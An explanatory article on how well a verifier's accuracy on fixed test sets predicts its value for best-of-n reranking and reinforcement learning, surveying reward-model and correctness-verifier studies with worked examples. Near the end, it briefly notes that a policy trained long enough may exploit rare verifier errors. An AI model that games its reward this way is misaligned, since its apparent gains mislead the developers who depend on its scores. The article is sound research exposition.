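# Why a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts its value for reranking and reinforcement learning

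## Verifiers, fixed test sets, and the two ways verifiers are used

A verifier is a program or model that scores an answer for correctness, with or without a reference answer to compare it against. The answers come from a separate language model, the policy, which writes solutions to problems, usually in mathematics, programming or science. Developers mostly judge a verifier by its static accuracy, the share of answers in a fixed, labeled set for which its verdict matches the label.

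Outside this test, a verifier has two uses, reranking and reinforcement learning. In reranking, it picks one of several answers that the policy has written for the same problem. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the verifier's scores serve as the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. High static accuracy does not guarantee that a verifier does either job well.

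### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifiers are rule-based answer checkers. A checker extracts the final answer from the policy's text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference, by exact string match, within a numerical tolerance or by symbolic algebra. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, that a checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. For computer programs, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For formal proofs, a proof assistant such as Lean checks the proof. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which the reward comes from a check against a reference answer or a test suite.

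Answer checkers need a reference answer and unit tests need a test suite, and a new problem may have neither. A trained scorer can be used without either. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*) sampled 100 solutions to each problem in a training set of school mathematics, labelled each solution by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a language model to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, this verifier's only inputs are the problem and the proposed solution. One known flaw is that the labels count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

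Other trained scorers rate each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers marked individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and a model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities into a single score, so five steps at 0.9 each give about 0.59.

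Other verifiers are language models that write out a judgement. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such method. In its simplest version, the model reads the problem and the solution, followed by a question asking whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes". In a second version, the model first writes a step-by-step critique of the solution, and the score is the probability of "Yes" averaged over several such critiques. A common shortcut, known as LLM-as-a-judge, is to prompt a general-purpose model for a verdict without training it for the task. The judge may or may not get a reference answer.

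Projects often use more than one kind of verifier. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used exact matching for one family of questions, a symbolic mathematics checker for arithmetic and competition problems, test cases for code, and a language-model judge given the reference answer for trivia and medical questions.

A preference reward model is similar to a trained scorer, but it learns from preferences instead of correctness labels. People, or a model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to give that answer the higher score. This training does not give a score of 0.7 a fixed meaning, and both answers may be wrong. A verifier can be trained with the same kind of loss. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained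 a verifier of mathematical answers with a standard preference-learning loss, but on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Scorers of whole answers are commonly called "outcome reward models" and scorers of steps "process reward models", but both judge correctness and are verifiers in the sense used here.

### What a fixed test set measures

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an example of a fixed test set for verifiers of mathematical reasoning. It contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models. Experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none, so any verifier can be tested on the same solutions.

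For a verifier that accepts or rejects, the result of such a test fits in a table of four counts. Take an invented set of 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 810 (true positives) | 90 (false negatives) | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 20 (false positives) | 80 (true negatives) | 100 |

The standard measures are ratios of these counts.

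- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (810 + 80) / 1,000, or 89%.
- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct: 810 / 830, or about 97.6%.
- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts: 810 / 900, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts: 20 / 100, or 20%.

A verifier that accepts every answer would be right about all 900 correct answers and wrong about all 100 incorrect ones. Its accuracy would be 90%, one point higher than the previous verifier's, even though its output doesn't help tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Its false positive rate would be 100%, and its precision would equal the share of correct answers in the set.

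Benchmark designers know the problem and have a standard remedy. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, a benchmark of verifiers that AI agents write as executable programs, average the true positive rate with the share of wrong answers rejected, then rescale the result so that any constant verdict scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100. On that scale the verifier in the table gets 70 and the one that accepts everything gets 0. (The rescaled figure equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which statisticians call the Youden index.)

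Many verifiers return a score instead of a verdict, so the four counts depend on the threshold for acceptance. At a lower threshold, the verifier accepts more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A verifier that returns only yes or no gives a single point on this plot.

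The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses it to one number with a convenient reading. As *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(score of correct > score of wrong) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

Scores unrelated to correctness give 0.5, and a perfect separation gives 1.

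Pairwise accuracy, which is closely related to AUC, is the share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. It is the usual static measure for preference reward models, whose test sets consist of such pairs, normally two answers to the same prompt. AUC over a whole test set also compares answers to different problems. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't measure calibration, which is whether an answer scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being correct.

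### Choosing among several answers

The most common way to rerank is best-of-*n*. The policy generates *n* answers to a problem, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Cobbe and colleagues used this method, usually with 100 answers per problem.

Suppose the right answer to some problem is 36 and the policy writes four solutions, in this order:

| Solution | Final answer | Correct? | Verifier's score |
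|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | yes | 0.6 |
| 2 | 36 | yes | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | no | 0.9 |
| 4 | 12 | no | 0.2 |

The verifier gets three of the four verdicts right at an acceptance threshold of 0.5, so its static accuracy is 75%. Best-of-4 returns solution 3, which is wrong.

Rejection sampling uses only the verdict. The policy generates one answer at a time, and the system returns the first one that the verifier accepts. In the example, it returns solution 1, but it could have returned solution 3 if the solutions had been drawn in a different order. Real systems cap the number of attempts, so they need a rule for when no answer is accepted. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, allowed ten attempts and then kept the last answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counts a problem with no accepted answer as a failure.

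For a single problem the probability of success has a simple form. Let *p* be the chance that the policy's answer is correct, and let TPR and FPR be the verifier's true and false positive rates on that problem. The chance that a draw is both correct and accepted is *a* = TPR × *p*, and the chance that the verifier accepts it at all is *s* = *a* + FPR × (1 − *p*). Under Iyengar's rule, with independent draws, at most *N* attempts end in a correct answer with probability

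(*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor is the verifier's precision on that problem. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. If a verifier gives only scores of 0 or 1, best-of-*n* with random tie-breaking is equivalent to rejection sampling with *n* attempts that returns a rejected answer when the verifier accepts none.

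Score-weighted voting combines verifier scores with majority voting. Plain majority voting, also called self-consistency, groups the solutions by final answer and returns the most frequent one, without using a verifier. The weighted version adds up the scores in each group and returns the final answer with the largest total. In the example, 36 has a total of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and 40 has 0.9, so the vote corrects the mistake that best-of-4 made. Montgomery and colleagues describe the method as a guard against the occasional wrong solution with a very high score. It requires final answers that can match, so it suits numbers better than essays or programs.

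### Supplying the reward in training

In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One round of GRPO works as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of *G* answers to one problem. Shao and colleagues used 64.
2. The verifier or reward model gives each answer a reward, *r*₁ to *r*_*G*.
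3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how the answer did relative to its own group.
4. An update to the policy's parameters makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that keep the policy from moving too far at once.
5. The updated policy writes new answers, and the round starts again.

The group-relative advantage of answer *i* is

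*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_*G*)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_*G*)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Some variants leave out the division, as Gupta and Joshi note. Either way, adding the same amount to every reward in a group changes nothing. And when all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no learning signal, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) connects with problems that are much too easy or much too hard for the policy.

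Using the verifier's scores for the four solutions above as rewards gives a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the advantages are +0.2, −0.2, +1.4 and −1.4. Training would most strongly reinforce solution 3, which is wrong, and slightly penalize solution 2, which is correct. A perfect checker would give rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and therefore advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

### From the test to the use

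A static test averages a verifier's accuracy over a fixed set of answers, often from many problems and several models. Reranking and reinforcement learning both compare answers to one problem, all from one policy, and favor high-scoring answers. Best-of-*n* returns the answer with the highest score. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy's answers toward whatever the verifier rewards over many rounds, so the verifier may eventually be scoring text unlike anything in the test set. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, criticizes benchmarks in its field for reporting a single agreement rate on one fixed set, which leaves out what happens once a policy is optimized against the verifier.

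There is still a case for fixed sets. Zheng and colleagues argue that best-of-*n* results give little detail about how well a verifier finds errors and depend heavily on the model that wrote the solutions. A fixed set at least gives every verifier the same solutions to judge.

For selection, the measure of interest is lift, the gain in true accuracy from selecting with the verifier instead of picking one of the policy's answers at random. In the four-answer example, a random pick is right half the time and best-of-4 is wrong, so the lift on that problem is −50 percentage points. For rejection sampling, Lu and colleagues use a version they call verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the policy's accuracy. It equals the lift with unlimited attempts.

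A verifier with higher accuracy can have lower lift, as the table of 1,000 answers shows. We assume for simplicity that every problem has the same rates. With unlimited attempts, the verifier in the table has a lift of 97.6% − 90%, or 7.6 points, while the verifier that accepts everything has higher accuracy and zero lift. If the first verifier is used on harder problems, where the policy is right only 10% of the time, and its true and false positive rates stay at 90% and 20%, its accuracy drops from 89% to 81%. Its precision also drops, to about 33%, but that is now compared with a 10% chance that a random pick is right, so the lift triples to about 23 points. The lift is larger partly because there is more room to improve. When the policy is already right 90% of the time, even a perfect verifier can add at most 10 points.

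For reinforcement learning, the corresponding result is the change in the policy's true accuracy after training. Measuring it directly requires a training run, and much of the appeal of static tests is that they take less compute.

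## How well test accuracy predicts downstream results

To test whether static accuracy is a useful predictor, researchers measure the accuracy of several verifiers or reward models on a fixed set, use each one for best-of-*n* or for training, and correlate accuracy with the downstream results. Reinforcement learning studies compare only a few models because training runs are expensive. Most of the early evidence concerns preference reward models. Studies of correctness verifiers are newer and mostly report a stronger link between accuracy and downstream results.

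### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test on preference reward models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. Such a test compares the reward used in training with an oracle reward, a trusted measure of success. Nobody has an oracle for human preferences, so they used a reward model instead. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same preference data, but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a different share of the training pairs for each. They then used each of the ten in turn as the oracle and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the proxy and the oracle gave the higher score to the same answer. The pairs came from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for preference reward models.

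The quantity to predict was policy regret, which is how far a policy optimized for the proxy falls short of the best policy available, judged by the oracle. If *J*(π) is the average oracle reward of policy π, then

regret = (*J*_max − *J*(π)) / (*J*_max − *J*_min)

The maximum and minimum run over all policies within a fixed distance of the starting policy π₀. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of a policy's answers has shifted. Since the best such policy is unknown, Wen and colleagues estimated regret with a normalized drop ratio:

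NDR = (*J*(π) − *J*(π₀)) / (*J*(π\*) − *J*(π₀))

Here π\* is the policy optimized directly for the oracle, with the same settings. If optimizing for the oracle raises the average oracle reward from 1 to 3, and optimizing for the proxy raises it from 1 to 2.5, the ratio is 0.75. Despite the name, a high ratio is good, because it is the share of the possible gain that optimizing for the proxy achieves.

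They optimized with best-of-*n*, using 1,280 answers per prompt, and separately with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, limits the size of each update. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, which many projects subtract from the reward to keep a policy near its starting point. The correlations between accuracy and NDR were as follows:

| | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Mean reciprocal rank |
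|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| PPO | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The last column measures how well accuracy identifies the proxy with the best policy. It is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the most accurate proxy's policy among all the policies. Picking at random from nine proxies would average about 0.31, and always picking the best would score 1.

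Wen and colleagues call the relationship "weak", although correlations of 0.64 and 0.75 are moderate to strong by the usual conventions. The word better describes how well accuracy predicts the result for an individual reward model. With a correlation of 0.75, knowing a model's accuracy narrows the spread of likely outcomes by about a third, and with 0.64, by less than a quarter. Their plots accordingly show proxies with similar accuracy but very different ratios.

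The coefficients are also less precise than two decimal places suggest. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models, so they are far from independent. For PPO with no KL penalty, the Pearson correlation is 0.70 and the Spearman correlation is 0.48 in an appendix to the same paper, compared with 0.64 and 0.61 in the main results. In that appendix, a moderate KL penalty raised the Spearman correlation to 0.67 but lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.52 to 0.40, meaning that accuracy became better at ordering the whole group but worse at identifying its best member.

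When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of flipping labels, accuracy correlated much less with best-of-*n* results across the ten reward models than it had across models that differed in size and architecture. They suspect that the ten were too similar in accuracy to tell apart. They also tested publicly available reward models with best-of-32 on a chat benchmark. Here too, results tended to improve with accuracy, but they differed widely between reward models of similar accuracy.

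### Which test sets predict best

The same accuracy measure can predict well or badly depending on what is in the test set. For best-of-*n*, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on a category of prompts was usually the best predictor of results in that category. Results in mathematics had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 with accuracy on code prompts. The pattern disappeared for PPO, where accuracy on mathematics prompts barely predicted results in mathematics (0.15). One possible reason is that PPO trains a single policy on all the prompts together, so a reward model's errors on one kind of prompt can affect the policy's answers to another. Replacing test prompts with reworded ones also steadily weakened the correlation for PPO, but weakened it less for best-of-*n*.

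In this experiment, testing a reward model on answers from the policy it would be used with didn't reliably make its accuracy a better predictor of downstream results. With answers sampled only from the policy, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 for best-of-*n* and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for the original RewardBench answers, which came from many models. The quality of the answers mattered more. Best-of-*n* results were easiest to predict from pairs of a middling answer and a poor one. PPO results were easiest to predict from pairs of a very good answer and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further, into the range where most answers are good.

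Using five answers per prompt instead of two, and computing accuracy over all ten possible pairs, slightly raised the Spearman correlation between accuracy and downstream results, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-*n* and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Other rank statistics predicted these results about as well as accuracy did, but calibration error, computed from the gaps between scores, predicted them very poorly (0.17 and 0.06). For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. After accounting for the pairwise comparisons needed to rank the extra answers, the benefit remained for best-of-*n* but mostly vanished for PPO.

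### Why equal accuracy can give unequal results

A simple model shows what accuracy would reveal if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose that the proxy reward is the oracle reward plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. An answer with a very high proxy score then usually owes part of it to luck, so selecting for the proxy brings a smaller gain in the oracle reward. Wen and colleagues show that the share of the proxy gain that is real is

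*d* = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

where σ_r² is the variance of the oracle reward and σ² the variance of the noise. They computed the link between *d* and accuracy numerically, but it has a closed form:

*d* = cos²(π × (1 − accuracy))

In this formula, π is the mathematical constant (about 3.14). Under these assumptions, accuracy alone would determine how much of the proxy gain becomes real gain. The fraction would be half for a reward model with 75% accuracy and about 90% for one with 90% accuracy.

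The experiments did not follow the formula. When the oracle was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, the oracle reward hardly fell as selection by the proxies intensified. When the oracle was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, the oracle reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Real errors must therefore have some structure that independent noise lacks, and pairwise accuracy misses it because it counts all errors alike.

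### Good reward models that accuracy does not separate

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, also of preference reward models, in *RewardBench 2*. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing earns 25%. The final score is an average over six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety.

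RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-*n* results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, and the average results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models but rejected them because so many of the 16 answers were correct that choosing among them was no longer a good test of the reward model. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a policy with a lot of room for improvement.

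They then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | After best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own lineage, with familiar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 from the same lineage, trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
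| 3 from a different lineage | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 from the same lineage, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

(The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

The nine reward models in the first row span 19 points in benchmark score, but the policies trained on them with PPO span barely one point. The correlation between the two scores in this group is about −0.26, and the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. Adding the three deliberately bad reward models raises the correlation to 0.88, almost entirely because of the contrast between bad reward models and acceptable ones.

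The three reward models in the third row had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at best-of-16, yet PPO training with the top scorer left the policy at 54.5, hardly better than where it started. These reward models had been initialized from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in later training. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run also did worse, though by less. A second setting of the KL penalty did not close the gap. Scores on other benchmarks, including Preference Proxy Evaluations, also tracked best-of-*n* well and PPO poorly, so the pattern is not specific to RewardBench 2.

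The experiment doesn't explain why lineage matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from the model they started from, but this preference alone doesn't explain why a reward model of a different lineage would select good answers yet train a bad policy. The experiment included only three such reward models, all built on the same Llama model.

### The "accuracy paradox"

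*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that too much accuracy does harm. Chen and colleagues used PPO to train three small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. The reward models were trained to assess relevance, factuality and completeness, so they are closer to verifiers than ordinary preference reward models are. Chen and colleagues stopped training these reward models at different points to get a range of accuracies, and found that the moderately accurate ones produced the best policies.

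The design gives several reasons for caution. "High" accuracy here meant at most 69% for relevance, 77% for factuality and 70% for completeness. The graders that scored the finished policies were also reward models, with accuracies of about 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than the best reward models under test. A policy could score well because its reward model shared the graders' mistakes. Accuracy varied with the amount of reward-model training, which can also change the size and spread of the rewards, and Chen and colleagues reported clear differences in both. They located the best policies on plotted surfaces and did not estimate how much repeated runs would differ.

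The result is evidence that the most accurate reward model available need not give the best policy, and the PPO results of Malik and colleagues support this claim more firmly. However, the result is poor evidence that moderate accuracy is ideal. To show that, an experiment would have to vary accuracy while holding the spread of the rewards constant, and grade the policies with something much more reliable than the reward models.

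### Verifiers of correctness

The strongest evidence that test accuracy predicts downstream results comes from mathematics and science. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,530 solutions to college-level problems. Experts labeled each solution twice, once for whether the final answer matches the reference and once for whether the reasoning is also sound. The second label identifies solutions that reach the right answer by a wrong method, such as using the circumference formula to compute the area of a circle of radius 2. To keep the benchmark hard, Wang and colleagues had one language model judge every solution eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts differed.

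They then trained two base models (8 and 14 billion parameters) for 300 steps of PPO, using different verifiers for the reward. The table shows each verifier's accuracy on the stricter label and the trained policy's average score on seven benchmarks.

| Verifier | Accuracy on PRIME (%) | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 65.9 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3 | 34.2 | 40.7 |
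| Qwen3-4B | 75.2 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7 | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6 | 41.7 | 47.1 |

Across the five model-based verifiers, test accuracy accounts for 93.7% of the variation in policy scores for the smaller policy and 92.0% for the larger (*R*² from a linear fit). The corresponding correlations, about 0.97 and 0.96, are far higher than those for preference reward models.

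But with only five points, both correlations are very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to almost 1 for the first and from about 0.5 to almost 1 for the second. The fit also excludes Math-Verify, the rule-based checker in the top row. Including it lowers *R*² to about 0.59 for the 8B policy and 0.85 for the 14B policy. With the 8B policy, Math-Verify gave a better result than two verifiers whose accuracy was 7 and 9 points higher.

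The choice of label also matters. For the same five verifiers, accuracy on the final-answer label gives an *R*² of only about 0.55 and 0.44. Wang and colleagues also trained policies with GPT-OSS-120B checking only the final answer. The average fell to 37.1 for the 8B policy and 43.2 for the 14B one, from 41.7 and 47.1 when the verifier also judged the reasoning. This suggests that accuracy predicts training results best when the test and the reward are based on the same judgment, and that judgment is the one that matters for the policy.

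*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a second favorable result on a smaller scale. It tested language models as judges on 1,000 questions with reference answers, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Three of the judges, with accuracies of 73%, 81% and 92%, were then used to filter training data. A mathematics model wrote 64 solutions to each training question, a judge discarded those it marked wrong, and ordinary fine-tuning on the rest produced a new model. On three mathematics tests, data from the 92% judge consistently gave better models than data from the 73% judge. Because this was fine-tuning on selected answers rather than reinforcement learning, the new model had no chance to adapt its answers to the judge's errors.

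Gupta and Joshi report that, in the version of *VerifyBench* published in 2026, judges with accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, and judges at 92% or more improved it. The two figures match the accuracies of judges in the earlier experiment, so they may well be based on very few judges. The accuracy at which judges start to help could be anywhere between the two, and it would also vary with the benchmark. Qwen3-4B, the 92% judge, scores only 72% on the harder version of the same test, where it slightly outscores the larger Qwen3-32B (96% on the standard version).

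The survey also cites xVerify, a language model trained to compare final answers with a reference. It is far more accurate than Math-Verify as a classifier, but was only 0.8 points better as a training reward. This can happen when the extra accuracy comes from types of answer that seldom come up in training. In tests by Yan and colleagues, Math-Verify correctly judged 84% of responses with numerical answers, 19% with multiple-choice answers and 9% with free text. Its overall accuracy of 46% would therefore be a poor guide to a training run on problems with numerical answers.

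### Judges that apply a rubric

Some tasks, such as medical advice, fall between preference and correctness, and a rubric lists what a good answer should and should not contain. A language-model judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is a weighted sum. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) screened 52 such judges and selected 12 to train policies on medical, legal and financial tasks. They measured each judge's agreement with three frontier models using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The same frontier models graded the trained policies.

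Agreement was useful for identifying one very weak judge. On the hard medical tasks, the judge with an F1 of 0.54 produced poor policies, and the smallest policy scored well below its untrained baseline. Agreement was less useful for comparing judges with higher F1 scores. Two Gemma judges with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.76 led to the same policy score, 0.34, while a Qwen3 8B judge with an F1 of about 0.76 produced policies below the baseline. On the full medical set, GPT-OSS-20B had higher agreement than Grok 4.20 but led to a lower policy score, 0.37 compared with 0.46.

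Plesner and colleagues note that F1 gives every criterion equal weight, while the reward weights the criteria and GRPO compares the totals within a group of answers to one prompt. A judge may therefore err on many minor criteria and still order the answers correctly. The format of the reward can also matter. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges that gave ratings trained better policies than judges that gave true-or-false verdicts, although their judgments were not consistently more accurate. One likely reason is that ratings can separate answers that would receive the same true-or-false verdict.

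### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the range of scorers each one tested. A correlation depends on how much the scorers differ, so adding a few very poor ones can raise it without making it any easier to choose between good ones. The 17 PPO runs by Malik and colleagues are the clearest example. The five PRIME verifiers differ by only 8 points of accuracy, but the benchmark consists entirely of solutions that are hard to judge, so those 8 points may reflect large differences in ability that an easier test might barely show.

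Whether a verifier judges preference or correctness probably also affects how well its test accuracy predicts downstream results, though less than it first seems. Benchmarks with reference answers measure much the same thing that a correctness verifier is meant to reward. Preference reward models learn from judgments about helpfulness and style, but Malik and colleagues evaluated the resulting policies partly on mathematics and code. However, xVerify is a correctness verifier, and its large advantage in accuracy brought almost no advantage in training. Even when a verifier has a definite target, the errors it makes on a test set may not be the ones that affect the policy.

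The optimizer has a more consistent effect. In both studies that compared the two, accuracy predicted best-of-*n* results better than PPO results. Best-of-*n* leaves the policy unchanged, while PPO changes it, and PPO's results also depend on its settings and the randomness of the training run. Accuracy also doesn't measure how large the gaps between rewards are, which affects how fast the policy learns.

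Test accuracy may look like a better predictor than it is because of how long studies train and which checkpoints they report. Wang and colleagues trained for 300 steps, Chen and colleagues stopped runs that moved too far from the starting policy, and Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each configuration. These are sensible ways to get a good policy, but they can hide a later decline. If a policy finds a rare verifier error only after a thousand steps, a 300-step run would not show the effect.

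On this evidence, static accuracy is useful for rejecting bad verifiers and reward models, and it can rank them reasonably well for best-of-*n* when the policy is weak enough that selecting among its outputs matters. It is much less reliable for ranking the good ones as sources of reward, because one that scores several points higher may train a policy that is no better, or even worse. Comparing accuracies across reward models of different lineages, or across verifiers that check different things, is also unsafe.

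Plesner and colleagues tested a rule that uses accuracy only as a minimum requirement. They chose the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, or the cheapest of all if none qualified. On average, the rule captured 82% of the best judge's improvement at less than 1% of the frontier models' grading cost. On the full set of medical tasks, it captured only 46%.

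## Ranking answers to one problem versus sorting all answers

A verifier's score for an answer has two parts, one that depends on the problem and one that depends on the answer. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, writes the score of answer *i* to problem *x* as

*s*ₓᵢ = *m*ₓ + *e*ₓᵢ

where *m*ₓ is the average score of the answers to that problem and *e*ₓᵢ is how far this answer's score lies above or below the average.

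Best-of-*n* compares answers that share the same *m*ₓ, so the answer with the highest score is the one with the highest *e*ₓᵢ. In the group-relative advantage, *m*ₓ cancels out. A verifier's ability to tell that a problem is easy therefore does not help in either use, but it improves the verifier's result on a test that pools answers to many problems.

Some other uses depend on both parts. Rejection sampling can compare the whole score with a fixed threshold. In score-weighted voting, adding the same amount to every score favors the most frequent answer, so a large *m*ₓ makes the result more like a plain majority vote.

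### Two opposite verifiers

Suppose half the problems in a test set are easy, and 90% of the policy's answers to them are correct. The other half are hard, and only 10% of the answers to them are correct. The first verifier detects only a problem's difficulty, so it gives every answer to an easy problem 0.9 and every answer to a hard problem 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepts all answers to the easy problems and rejects all answers to the hard ones, and 90% of its verdicts are right.

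Its global AUC, computed over the whole set, is also 0.90. A randomly chosen correct answer comes from an easy problem 90% of the time, and a randomly chosen wrong answer comes from a hard problem 90% of the time. Both happen with probability 0.81, in which case the correct answer scores higher. The two answers come from problems of the same kind, and therefore tie, with probability 0.18. Counting each tie as half a win gives 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

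The usual safeguards don't reveal the problem. The true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 10%, so the verifier would get 80 out of 100 on the rescaled measure that Yin and colleagues use. It is perfectly calibrated, and its precision over the whole set is 40 points higher than the policy's accuracy. But all the answers to a given problem have the same score, so best-of-*n* picks one at random and the lift is zero. In training, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing.

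The second verifier scores correct answers to easy problems at 0.4 and wrong ones at 0.3. On hard problems, it scores correct answers at 0.9 and wrong ones at 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, it rejects every answer to an easy problem and accepts every answer to a hard one, so only 10% of its verdicts are right. No other threshold brings its accuracy above 55%. Yet it always scores a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same problem, so best-of-*n* picks a correct answer whenever the policy has produced one.

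| | Recognizes only difficulty | Ranks only within problems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | 90% | 10% |
| Global AUC | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| AUC within each problem | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Correct after picking at random | 50% | 50% |
| Correct after best-of-4 | 50% | 67% |
| Correct after best-of-16 | 50% | 91% |

The second verifier is also as good as a perfect checker for GRPO, at least in the version that divides by the standard deviation. If one of four answers to a hard problem is correct, the rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and the advantages are +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages. But this verifier is useless for rejection sampling at a threshold of 0.5, because it accepts every answer to a hard problem and no answer to an easy one.

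### How much of a real score is difficulty

Real scores fall between these extremes, but several studies have found scores closer to the first. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested certainty scores on five models' answers to competition mathematics and science questions. These scores summarize how strongly a model favors its top choices for each next word, and they need no separate verifier. With one of the better scores, a correct answer ranked above a wrong answer to a different question 80.1% of the time, but above a wrong answer to the same question only 58.3% of the time. The pooled AUC was 0.799, almost identical to the first figure, because about 99% of the pairs of correct and wrong answers came from different questions.

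Each answer can be paired with a few answers to its own problem and with all the answers to every other problem. In any large test set, pairs from different problems therefore far outnumber pairs from the same problem, and the pooled AUC reveals very little about within-problem ranking.

Part of the difference that Zhou and colleagues found comes from questions that a model always or never answers correctly. These affect only comparisons between questions, because ranking answers within a question requires both correct and wrong ones. Without them, the same score's ability to order questions by difficulty fell from 0.740 to 0.666, where 0.5 is chance. Its ability to rank answers within a question was 0.615, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically clear.

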